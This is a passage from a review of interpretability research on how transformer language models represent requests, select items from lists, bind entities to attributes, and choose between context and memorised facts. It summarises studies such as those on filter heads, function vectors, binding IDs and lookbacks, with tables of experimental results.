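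The study covered 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. The tasks ranged from translation and factual recall to tracking variables and completing code. In 106 combinations of model and task, the unaltered model was right more than 70 per cent of the time. In 98 of these, request-patching at the best layer gave the combined answer at least 70 per cent of the probability that the model normally assigns to the right answer.

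It failed in large models on a pattern-matching task, where the prompt lists random pairs such as "etmNX:TzgIS" and then repeats the first half of one. Variengien and Winsor suspect this task is too simple for large models to need the same two stages. In smaller models, the request for this task took effect at earlier layers than the requests for other tasks, which would make sense if the model only has to copy earlier tokens to form the request.

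Request-patching is much better evidence of a general mechanism than the circuit in GPT-2 small, since the same intervention worked on stories, lists and code. But it moves the entire vector at one position, so it shows where and when the model holds the request, not which components wrote it or which directions carry it. Quirke could not move an arithmetic operation between prompts with one head or a few. Request-patching may have succeeded because the full vector includes the contributions of every head and MLP up to that layer, though the tasks were also different.

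The heads that carried out the request varied from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-2.8B, Variengien and Winsor found heads that retrieve the city only when it has a particular name, such as "Cusco". They also compared the patched run with an ordinary prompt that combined the second story with the first question. The direct effects and attention patterns of the model's components differed by less than 12 per cent, so the moved vector evidently triggered the normal retrieval process. Although different heads retrieve different answers, they can respond to a request held in the same place. The request is therefore a kind of reusable controller, in the sense that many components read it.

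### A condition inside the query

A request affects where a head reads only if the head turns it into a query. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) examined these queries in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. A typical prompt lists "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen", asks for the fruit and ends with "Answer:". At the end of this prompt, certain heads in the middle layers attend to "Peach". The paper calls these filter heads, after the programming function that selects the items in a list that meet a condition.

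Sen Sharma and colleagues recorded the queries of these heads and inserted them into a second prompt, which had a different list and a request for a vehicle. If the queries encoded the condition "is a fruit", the heads should attend to the fruit in the new list, and they did. Replacing the query of a single head was often not enough to change the answer, because the other heads' queries still encoded "is a vehicle". The researchers therefore searched for a set of heads that together could change it and found 79, less than 2 per cent of the model's heads. When they replaced all 79 queries, the model ranked the fruit above every other item in the new list in 86.3 per cent of test prompts.

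Sen Sharma and colleagues took queries from prompts that asked for a fruit when the list contained none. These queries still worked about 80 per cent of the time, so they must encode the condition itself rather than an answer, such as "peach", that is matched with a similar item. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" produced a query for items that were either one, which worked 65 per cent of the time.

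Another experiment tested the keys. The researchers inserted the query for fruit, then swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item. The model chose the unrelated item in 432 of 552 cases. So the key carries the item's category, and the match between query and key determines which item the model selects.

The researchers had identified the 79 heads using categories of objects, but the same heads could also transfer other kinds of conditions. Their success rate was 83.6 per cent for professions, 57.6 per cent for the country of a landmark and 50.4 per cent for nationalities. It was only 4.1 per cent for rhymes, which suggests that these heads compare meanings rather than sounds. Conditions also transferred between languages and between lists in different formats.

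Sen Sharma and colleagues then ablated the filter heads by letting the last token read only the first token of the prompt through them. They identified a separate set of heads for each task and tested only prompts that the intact model answered correctly.

| Task | Heads removed | Accuracy without filter heads (%) | Accuracy without random heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the item that fits | 79 | 22.5 | 99.6 |
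| Choose it by letter | 45 | 0.4 | 100 |
| Name the first item that fits | 81 | 13.1 | 97.3 |
| Name the last item that fits | 145 | 9.2 | 99.4 |
| Count the items that fit | 64 | 89.8 | 99.2 |
| State whether any item fits | 21 | 98.6 | 99.2 |

The model needs these heads to pick an item from a list but hardly needs them to count items or check whether one is present. The ablation can't show that the heads control the choice, because cutting off their attention stops them from retrieving the item as well as from selecting it. Replacing their queries gives better evidence, because it changes only what the heads match and leaves them able to read.

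Filter heads are therefore a reusable mechanism for selecting items by their meaning. They are less convincing as the source of control. All 79 heads have the same condition in their queries, so they presumably read it from the residual stream, and the experiments don't trace which earlier components wrote it there.

### Selecting while reading

The transfer of conditions depended on the question coming after the list. When Sen Sharma and colleagues put the question first, replacing the queries had almost no effect, although the intact model answered 99.3 per cent of questions correctly in either order.

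A token's vectors can't reflect later text, so the model can check items against the question as it reads them only if the question comes first. It can then store the result with each item, and at the end it only has to find the item marked as a match.

To test this, Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced the vectors at each item with vectors for the same word taken from a text without a question. This would erase any mark. Accuracy fell to 46.1 per cent when the question came first but stayed at 96.1 per cent when it came last.

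They also moved the mark to a different item. To do this, they gave that item vectors from a prompt whose question it answered, and gave every other item vectors from prompts whose questions it did not answer. They then replaced the residual stream at the end of the prompt with vectors from a prompt that asked for something else. When the question came first, the model chose the marked item if they made this last replacement in the early or middle layers, even though the item met neither the condition in the original prompt nor the one in the prompt that supplied the end vectors. When the question came last, the mark had little influence.

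When the question comes first, the model does part of the selecting while it stores the information, so a search for control at the last token would miss that part. The two strategies can also operate together. Sen Sharma and colleagues took queries from prompts with the question first and inserted them into prompts with the question last, and the queries still transferred the condition 39.8 per cent of the time.

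Marks on the items could also limit request-patching, because they remain in the cache when someone replaces only the vector at the last token. When Sen Sharma and colleagues moved residual stream vectors between two prompts that both had the question first, the model still favoured the item the original question asked for. But Variengien and Winsor included stories with the question first, and request-patching fell short in only 8 of their 106 combinations. Marking items may matter less in stories, which don't present candidates in a list, but neither study tested this.

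### Tasks shown by example

A prompt can also convey a task through examples, without an explicit instruction. After "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a model is likely to continue with "slow". Something in the model has to represent the task the examples share, which here is giving opposites.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted such a representation. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, they proceeded as follows:

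1. They ran the model on many prompts that demonstrate the same task and averaged each head's output at the last token.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrated the task.
3. While the model read a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
4. They repeated this for every head and selected the ten that raised the probability most, averaged over many tasks.

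The function vector for a task t is the sum of the ten average outputs:

v(t) = a₁(t) + a₂(t) + … + a₁₀(t)

Here aᵢ(t) is the average output of head i on prompts that demonstrate task t. The heads are the same for every task, but their outputs differ. These heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples.

Todd and colleagues then added this vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. They tested six tasks, including opposites, plurals and translation into French, and counted only questions that the model answered correctly when shown ten examples. Given a word with no examples, GPT-J answered correctly 5.5 per cent of the time without the function vector and 57.5 per cent with it. For Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed 'The word "daily"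 means' with "every day", but wrote "tous les jours" when the vector for translation into French was added.

The vector does more than make certain words likely. When Todd and colleagues added it in late layers, it had hardly any effect, which suggests that it works by triggering computations in the layers that follow. They also built vectors that favour the same 100 words as the original when converted directly into token scores. When the task was to give a word's opposite, the original vector gave an accuracy of 48.2 per cent and the reconstructed one 4.8 per cent.

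Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, independently arrived at a similar idea. They describe the model as compressing all the examples into one task vector, which then determines how it processes the new input. Their method takes a vector from the residual stream, whereas Todd and colleagues add up the outputs of selected heads. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) shows the procedure on a made-up task of copying whatever precedes an "@" sign. The vector comes from prompts with 60 examples each and replaces the vector at the equals sign in a prompt with no examples.

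*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that inserting a task vector should work better than giving no examples and nearly as well as giving the examples themselves. GPT-J's function vectors meet the first condition but clearly miss the second, since they recover only 57.5 per cent of the answers that ten examples produce. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt, but says that how these vectors form is poorly understood.

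For the most part, these vectors bear on how a model uses an item and not on how it finds one. If the prompt consists of the single word "fast", the vector for opposites determines what the model does with the word, and there is nothing to search for. Todd and colleagues' list tasks come closer to selection. Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to copy the first country, another to copy the last, and a third to name the capital of the first. Todd and colleagues combined the three vectors:

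last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy

The result should make the model answer "Paris". With it, the model answered correctly on 60 per cent of such lists, compared with 32 per cent when given ten examples of the combined task. Part of the vector therefore seems to determine which item the model takes from the list, and another part what it does with that item. But the method worked poorly for other combinations. When the task was to give the opposite of the last word, accuracy was 7 per cent, compared with 25 per cent with examples.

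Function vectors are another reusable kind of controller, because the same few heads convey many tasks. Their control is limited, since the one Quirke tested could not overcome an explicit request for the opposite. Nam and colleagues' results suggest that a model relies on partly different heads when it gets the task as an instruction.

It is unclear how function vectors relate to the queries of filter heads. Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced the queries of 79 function-vector heads as they had those of the filter heads, and the condition transferred in only 0.2 per cent of cases. The two groups clearly play different roles. But function-vector heads act through their outputs, so this test doesn't show whether those outputs help form the filter heads' queries.

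### Function-vector heads compared with induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* claimed that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, beyond literal copying. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two types of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

They gave every head two scores. The induction score is how much a head attends to the token due next in a repeated random sequence. The function-vector score is how much the head's average output raises the probability of the right answer when the examples are shuffled, as in Todd and colleagues' third step. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2 per cent on both scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. The scores were still related, since in most models a typical function-vector head had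 a higher induction score than about 90 to 95 per cent of all heads.

This relationship can mislead an ablation study. Some of the heads with the highest induction scores also help to convey the task, so the whole loss of accuracy from removing them may be wrongly attributed to induction. Yin and Steinhardt first found that ablating induction heads hurt accuracy more than ablating random heads. They then repeated the test with the top function-vector heads kept intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads did about as little damage as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads intact still greatly reduced accuracy. The difference between the two groups grew with model size, and in the smallest model they mattered about equally.

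Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of their disagreement with earlier work to different measures of in-context learning. They give a model ten examples and check its answer to an eleventh question, whereas earlier work measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On the earlier measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Induction heads may therefore help a model use repetition in a long text but contribute little to learning a task from examples.

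The comparison slightly favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt picked them for their effect on answers to prompts with examples, but picked induction heads for their attention to random tokens. They guarded against the most obvious form of this problem by using 26 tasks to choose the heads and 19 others to measure the damage. The function-vector heads therefore generalise across tasks to some extent, at least for prompts with examples.

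Induction heads also develop earlier than function-vector heads. In the Pythia models, they appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, while function-vector heads appeared after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the other direction. They suspect that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the more abstract function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may combine induction with something else, and their induction scores may fall as they take on more functions. But that would not easily explain why removing function-vector heads with low induction scores does so much damage.

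Yin and Steinhardt measured how function-vector heads affect the model's answers, but not how they affect where other heads attend. Researchers could test whether function-vector heads also direct retrieval by altering only what they contribute to later heads' queries and recording changes in where those later heads attend, as Wang and colleagues did for the queries of name-mover heads.

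## How does a model store facts from the context and keep track of which belong together?

A query can only retrieve what the model cached at earlier tokens. Suppose a prompt begins with "Ann has the pie, Bob has the jam, Tim has the tea" and ends with a question such as "What does Bob have?" or "Who has the tea?" When the model processes "jam", it hasn't seen the question yet, and later tokens can't change the cache entries at "jam". The model therefore has to store the three facts in a form that works for many possible questions.

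### Does a model prepare for later tokens?

Training scores a model at each position on how well it predicts the next token. The error at a later token depends partly on the keys and values the model reads from earlier tokens, so when training adjusts the weights to reduce that error, it also changes how the model computes those keys and values. This is how a model can learn to record at "jam" that the jam belongs to Bob, even though the record hardly helps to predict the comma that follows.

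In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two explanations for why earlier entries are useful later. Under pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because later positions will need it, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and this happens to be useful later too.

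Myopic training separates the two by blocking the training signal from later errors to earlier positions. A myopic model can still read earlier entries, but its training doesn't reward it for making them useful to later positions.

The first experiment used an artificial task that rewards computing values in advance. Each position holds a random number x. Usually the correct output is x itself, but sometimes it is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten preceding numbers. A two-layer model can hardly compute ten sines at once, so it does much better if it computes one at each position beforehand. In one version, the sum was the correct output only 1 per cent of the time, so the model would never need about 90 per cent of the sines. The normally trained model computed them anyway and had an error of 0.096. The myopic model had an error of 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 it would get by always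 outputting zero.

On ordinary text, preparation mattered much less. A small GPT-2 model had a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could not read earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so myopic training preserved about 94 per cent of the benefit of reading them. The gap between normal and myopic training grew with size in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, although Wu, Morris and Levine started those experiments with normally trained models.

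These losses are averages over all the tokens in passages of only 64 tokens. Few of those tokens depend on remembering who has what, so pre-caching could still be essential for storing such facts even though the average gap is small. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes a task for which pre-caching is essential. The model read a series of random tokens and then had to output those that had most often followed the token "A". As in an induction circuit, the first layer has to record at each position whether the preceding token was "A", even though this doesn't help predict the next random token. Myopic models failed to learn the task.

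Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny models on children's stories, where the loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with normal training. Probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from both kinds of model, so pre-caching must help with something other than simple syntax. They point out that stored information can also arise because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. A feature learned because it helps at one position will also appear at others where it has no immediate use.

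Storing information for later is different from planning what to write. Rofin and colleagues removed features from Gemma 2, a Google model, and measured whether this mainly changed the next prediction or later ones. Features that mainly affected later predictions contributed less than the others to forecasting the next few tokens. How far ahead a model prepares may depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that on text from an artificial grammar, a model's computations before it produced any output were related mainly to the next few tokens. On path-finding problems, those computations contained a relatively large amount of information about tokens further ahead.

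### Summaries at punctuation marks

The comma after "pie" would be a convenient place to store the fact that Ann has the pie, because it comes when the clause is complete and has little meaning of its own. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found such summaries at punctuation in short stories about people's moods. The study compared the effect of changing the activations at full stops with that of changing the activations at the phrases before them. Adding up to 22 tokens to the text raised the ratio of the first effect to the second from 0.29 to 1.15, so the model relied increasingly on the full stops as the text grew longer.

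*LLM-Microscope* (2025) tested the importance of punctuation and function words such as "the" and "and" by deleting them. Accuracy fell consistently, most of all on BABILong-4k, where the model has to find facts in a long text. The paper presents this as evidence that models store context in such tokens. But deletion also makes the text harder to parse and less like the models' training text, so accuracy might have fallen even if the models stored nothing in those tokens.

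Changing activations while leaving the text intact avoids this problem, but the results are hard to interpret for a different reason. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025), GPT-2 performed well when the researchers set the activations of every token except the question mark to zero in its fifth layer, but poorly when they did this only to the full stops, which left the question mark intact. They explain that the many other tokens diluted the question mark's influence, and performance did fall gradually as they restored more of those tokens. The full stops may therefore look necessary partly because other tokens compete with the question mark. The results also differed between GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma models, so transformers do not all seem to store information at punctuation in the same way.

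### A small model that learned what to store

Storage is easier to study in a model that does nothing else. *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* describes a transformer with two layers of two heads each and no MLPs, trained on a working-memory task adapted from experiments on people. The model tracks two registers, each holding one symbol. For a typical entry, such as "store, register 0, symbol 5", the model must output whether register 0 currently holds symbol 5. After that, "store" puts the new symbol in the register, while "ignore" leaves the old one there.

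Psychologists explain people's performance on such tasks with gates that control what enters memory and what comes out. The researchers found that the model's keys and queries had taken on these two functions. Its first layer gathered each entry's instruction, register and symbol at the symbol's position. In the second layer, the keys of "store" entries received 86.8 per cent of the attention and those of "ignore" entries 0.4 per cent.

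Path patching confirmed that the keys control what the model can retrieve. Changing only an entry's keys to those it would have had with "ignore" instead of "store" moved attention away from that entry in every case. Changing the register in the query made the model read the entry for the other register and change its answer accordingly.

An ignored symbol stays in the cache, but its key doesn't match the model's queries, and none of the query changes the researchers tried made the model attend to it. This counts against the argument in *The Giant Hippocampus*, because the keys and queries here let the model update some contents and protect others without erasing anything.

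A toy model like this can show that ordinary attention is enough for selective storage and that a model can learn it from training only on correct answers, but not that large language models use the same method. Even on this task, training didn't always produce this method. The researchers trained 20 more models that differed only in their random starting weights. Five answered every test question correctly, and the other 15 were right at least 94 per cent of the time. Many of those 15 failed the patching tests, with scores as low as 49 per cent, so they probably did the task some other way.

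### Tags that link a person to an item

The small model's input named a register for every symbol. The sentence about Ann, Bob and Tim has no such labels, so a model reading it needs another way to record that the jam goes with Bob. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that the model gives both members of a pair the same internal tag, which they call a binding ID. Ann and the pie would get tag 1, Bob and the jam tag 2, and Tim and the tea tag 3. To answer "What does Bob have?", the model would look for the item with Bob's tag.

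Feng and Steinhardt tested this mainly on LLaMA-30B, with texts that place, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. If the tags exist, copying activations from one text to another should copy the tags too. If "cheese" is the second item in another text, its activations should carry tag 2, and copying them to the position of "jam" should make the model answer that Bob has the cheese. The corresponding experiment with countries worked as predicted. They also altered the model's position encoding so that two items appeared to have swapped places in the text. This hardly changed the answers, so the model was not simply linking each person to the nearest item.

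The tags turn out to be vectors that the model adds to the representation of the word:

activation at item k = f(item) + b(k)

Here f(item) represents the item itself and b(k) represents tag k. To isolate the tags, Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations at the second item over many texts and subtracted the average at the first. Both positions held items from the same set, so the f terms roughly cancelled, leaving b(2) − b(1). Adding this difference to the first item and subtracting it from the second swaps their tags without changing the items.

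With two pairs in the text, the model originally answered correctly at least 99 per cent of the time. After Feng and Steinhardt swapped the tags of the two items, the model linked each person to the other's item and answered correctly at most 3 per cent of the time. Swapping the tags of the two people had the same effect. When they swapped both sets of tags, each person again matched the original item, and accuracy returned to at least 97 per cent. Random vectors of the same length made almost no difference.

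The tags also work fairly well across tasks. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones from other kinds of text. The table shows how accurately the model then answered questions about capitals. Guessing would give 33 per cent.

| Source of the inserted tags | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The same task | 88 |
| Texts that list all the people before all the countries | 87 |
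| Texts about fruit | 80 |
| Texts about coloured shapes | 71 |
| Short biographies | 47 |
| No tags | 30 |
| Random vectors | 31 |

Binding IDs are therefore good evidence for a shared format, at least for storing pairs. Feng and Steinhardt found them in every sufficiently large model in the two families they examined, and the interventions worked better in larger models. However, they also found that the model used a different method for one question-answering format. Their experiments started from tags the model had already written, so they don't show which components assign the tags.

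### Pointers and addresses

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, trace how a model writes such tags and later reads them. They mainly studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In their account, the tags are ordering IDs, which record whether something came first or second in the story. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's result, since the tags can still hold the order in which things first appear in a text when someone alters the position encoding.

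Prakash and colleagues call the basic operation a lookback. The model copies one piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, sits next to the content that the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the token where the model needs that content. The pointer shapes a query there, the address shapes a key, and a head that matches them retrieves the content, called the payload. In a simplified version with Bob and his jam, this happens twice:

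1. When the model reads "jam", it copies Bob's ordering ID, "second person", to that position as an address. Next to it is the ID of the jam, "second item".
2. When the question asks about Bob, the model copies "second person" to the last token as a pointer. The pointer matches the address at "jam", and a head brings back the payload, "second item".
3. "Second item" then serves as a pointer itself. It matches the same ID at the position of "jam", and this time a head brings back the word "jam".

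In an induction circuit, the model also prepares a key in advance, but it copies the earlier word only to the token that follows it. In a lookback, the model copies the ordering ID both to the content and to the token that will retrieve it.

To check the last step, Prakash and colleagues used a story that mentioned beer first and coffee second, where the correct answer was coffee. They replaced the vector at the last token with one from another story, where the answer was tea, the first drink. When they did this between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story, so the vector evidently encoded the answer's position. When they did it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so by then the vector held the drink itself. The model must therefore have retrieved the word between layers 52 and 56.

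Another experiment supports the claim that the pointer and the address come from the same source. The researchers replaced the activations at the characters and containers with those from a story that introduced them in the opposite order. If the model can recompute everything else, its answer should stay the same, because the pointer and the address both change and still match. When the researchers held the activations at the drinks fixed, so that only the pointer could change, the model named the other drink.

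Lookbacks let a model answer questions without working out every possible answer as it reads. The model stores addresses alongside the facts, and the question later supplies a pointer to the relevant address. The evidence comes from sets of 80 short stories, built from a template, about which the model had answered questions correctly. Each story has only two characters, so the order in which they appear is always enough to tell them apart.

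### Position, word or pointer

With longer lists, order alone stops being reliable. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found that they combine three ways of retrieving a linked item:

- The positional mechanism works out that the question concerns, say, the second pair, and retrieves the item from the second pair.
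- The lexical mechanism looks for the item linked to the word in the question, such as "Bob".
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself, which the model has obtained in an earlier step.

In an ordinary prompt, all three lead to the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore designed pairs of texts on which they lead to different ones. Add a fourth person to the running example, so that the original text is "Ann has the pie, Bob has the jam, Tim has the tea, Joe has the ale. What does Joe have?" The donor text is "Bob has the pie, Ann has the tea, Tim has the jam, Joe has the ale. What does Ann have?" Just before the model retrieves an answer, one replaces the vector at the last token of the original text with the vector from the donor text. There are then four possible answers:

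- "Jam" indicates the positional mechanism, because the donor question was about the second pair, and the jam is in the second pair of the original text.
- "Pie" indicates the lexical mechanism, because the donor question was about Ann, who has the pie in the original text.
- "Tea" indicates the reflexive mechanism, because the pointer was to the tea.
- "Ale" means that the replacement had no effect.

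The answer "tea" is ambiguous, however, because the donor vector might already contain the finished answer. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used donor texts whose answer, such as "cod", didn't occur in the original text. A pointer to "cod" would have nothing to match there, and the model did not answer "cod". When they replaced the vector one layer later, after the model had retrieved the word, it did answer "cod". The model was therefore able to name a word absent from the text, so the vector at the earlier layer held a pointer and not the answer itself.

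In Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers. Many others were items from neighbouring groups, which suggests that the model still represented the position roughly. Feng and Steinhardt had found that a model confuses tags that lie close together, which would explain these errors if neighbouring groups have similar tags.

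The answer's position in its group determined which of the other mechanisms helped. For "What does Bob have?", the answer comes at the end of "Bob has the jam", and the model used mainly the lexical mechanism. For "Who has the jam?", the answer comes at the beginning, and the model used the reflexive one. Because each token can only attend to earlier ones, the entry at "jam" can include the information that Bob has it, but the entry at "Bob" can't include anything about the jam. A query for "jam" therefore has no match at "Bob", so the model first has to get a pointer to Bob from elsewhere. When the answer was in the middle of a group of three, the model used both mechanisms.

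Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score of the item in group i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to groups p, l and r. Each bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each add to the score of just one item. N is a bell curve centred on p, so it also gives some weight to neighbouring groups. Its width σ varies with p, and the fitted curve is wider when p is in the middle of the list than when p is at either end. The weights w_lex and w_ref can also differ from group to group.

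They fitted the formula to Gemma's responses on one task and tested it on held-out combinations of p, l and r. The table shows how closely the formula's probabilities matched Gemma's (1 is a perfect match), by the answer's position in a group of three.

| Version of the formula | Answer first | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional mechanism | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
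| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position only, with a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, exact group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Same probability for every item | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The comparison that Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise, between the full formula (0.95 on average) and exact position (0.44), understates how well position alone predicts the model's answers. The exact-position formula puts all its probability on one group, so it does badly whenever the model spreads its probability over several, and it scores lower than giving every item equal probability. With a bell curve across groups instead, position alone scores 0.69 to 0.84. This is still clearly below the full formula, especially when the answer comes first in its group, so the other mechanisms are needed. The full formula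 describes averages over 150 interventions for each combination, and it may predict individual answers less well.

The weakness in the middle emerges as the list grows, and earlier evidence that models rely on position came mostly from lists of only two or three groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also inserted filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups. The mix of mechanisms changed little at first, but with 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism was weaker and the model had almost no positional information about the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest that this could help explain why models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long text.

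No single signal controls which item the model retrieves. The vector at the last token contains positional, lexical and reflexive signals, and a strong lexical or reflexive signal can compensate for a vague positional one.

### When a later sentence changes a fact

Suppose the text continues, "Then Bob swapped the jam for a cake." For the model to answer "cake", the new entry has to outweigh the one that links Bob to the jam, or the model has to combine the two when it reads them.

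The small gating model handled this by reading the latest entry stored for the register in question. When the researchers changed the register named in that entry's key, attention moved to an earlier entry for the right register. The same change to an older entry had no effect. The model made no mistakes, so it could not have been ignoring order. Answering "same" whenever a symbol has ever been stored in the register is right only 80 per cent of the time. The model's success may not extend far beyond its training, though. The researchers did not test longer or unfamiliar sequences, and they cite earlier work in which similar models learned a simpler one-register task but did poorly on sequences unlike those they had trained on.

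Evidence from a large model also suggests that a later sentence can change an answer by adding an entry. In Prakash and colleagues' stories, the characters at first know nothing of each other's actions, so when asked what Bob believes is in Carla's cup, the model should answer "unknown". If the story ends with "Bob can observe Carla's actions", the right answer becomes the drink she poured. The model has to apply the new sentence to an earlier event.

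The model appears to use another lookback to account for whether one character can observe the other. Prakash and colleagues took a story in which one character could not observe the other and replaced activations with those from a story in which the character could. Replacing them only at the sentence about observing changed the answer between layers 10 and 23. Replacing them only at the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. From layer 24 to 31, the answer changed only when both were replaced. One would expect this if the sentence holds an address and the later tokens hold a pointer, since replacing only one would stop them from matching. Their initial evidence suggests that the payload identifies the character being observed, which gives the model access to what that character did.

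This sentence adds to the earlier facts without contradicting them. Bob's cake is a harder case because the entries at "jam" and "cake" can both contain a link to Bob. A lexical query for "Bob" could match either, so the model would need other information, such as the order of the two events, to choose between them. The binding experiments don't show how it chooses, since no one in their texts exchanges one item for another. Guo and colleagues' results on outdated values suggest that the old entry still competes strongly with the new one.

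## What decides between the context and what the model learned in training?

The stories about jam and tea contain facts that a model could not have learned in training. Other prompts contradict the model's parametric knowledge, which this literature usually calls its memory. Given "The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?", the model can answer "London" from the context or "Warsaw" from memory.

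A model should rely on the context when a user pastes in a chapter of a novel or news from after its training, but on what it learned in training when the text contains an error or a deliberate falsehood. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) point out in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* that the right source can change within a conversation. A user might show the model a newspaper opinion piece and ask for its main argument, which depends only on the text. If the user then asks for criticisms, the model needs outside knowledge, because the piece may present misleading claims as settled fact.

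### Heads that favour memory and heads that favour context

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) combined 248 countries with false capitals to make nearly 63,000 prompts like the one about Poland. The more often a country's name occurred in the training text, the more often a model gave the real capital from memory instead of the false one in the prompt. Models were also less likely to repeat a false capital that was common in that text, such as Beijing, than an obscure one, such as Palikir. Among the models tested, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters, larger ones gave the real capital more often.

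They then looked for the heads behind each answer among the 384 in Pythia-1.4B, by calculating how much each head's output raised the score of the false capital compared with the real one. They picked one head that favoured memory and one that favoured the context, and multiplied each head's values by various factors. Multiplying the memory head's values by −0.7 had the largest effect. The share of answers with the false capital from the context rose from 26 to 86.2 per cent, and the share with the real capital fell from 43 to 4 per cent.

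This worked well as a switch in only one direction, since amplifying the memory head raised the share of real capitals only to 50 per cent. A negative factor also reverses the head's contribution rather than just silencing it. Yu and colleagues found that the head mainly promotes geographical words, and on CounterFact, a collection of facts from many fields, the same intervention made both answers less common. The head therefore seems to supply geographical knowledge. Reversing its contribution makes the real capital less likely, which would change the answer even if the choice between sources normally happened elsewhere.

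In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) traced how the two candidate answers reach the last token in GPT-2 XL by stopping that token from attending to one part of the prompt at a time. Information about the question arrived first and the candidate answers later. When the model answered from memory, its answer became more probable if they blocked attention to the false capital in the later layers, and less probable if they blocked attention to the country's name in the same sentence. They propose that MLPs in early layers add what the model knows about Poland to the vector at "Poland", and that later heads copy it from there. On this account, memory and context both reach the answer through attention to the prompt.

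Jin and colleagues distinguish "memory heads", which fetch the known answer, from "context heads", which copy the stated answer. Their method, PH3, finds both groups by path patching and removes one of them. They tested it on questions about capitals in eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. On average, removing context heads could raise the share of memory-based answers from 49.7 to 93.7 per cent, and removing memory heads could raise the share of context-based answers from 50.3 to 88.8 per cent. Removing a group worked in both directions, unlike changing a single head. But removing the heads that deliver one answer would favour the other no matter what normally decides between them.

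A third early study complicates the idea of a memory head. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 small 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The word "Redefine" encourages the model to go by the context, and the false answer scored higher than the true one 96 per cent of the time. The most active heads all attended to "Google". Those that favoured "Apple" worked mainly by lowering the score of "Google" and did little to raise that of "Apple", so a head can favour the remembered answer without recalling it. Ortu and colleagues substantially strengthened the true answer by multiplying a few attention weights.

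### Heads with mixed roles

Later work makes it doubtful that heads divide neatly into these two groups. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced Ortu and colleagues' findings on GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, but found that heads were much less specialised in Llama 3.1 8B.

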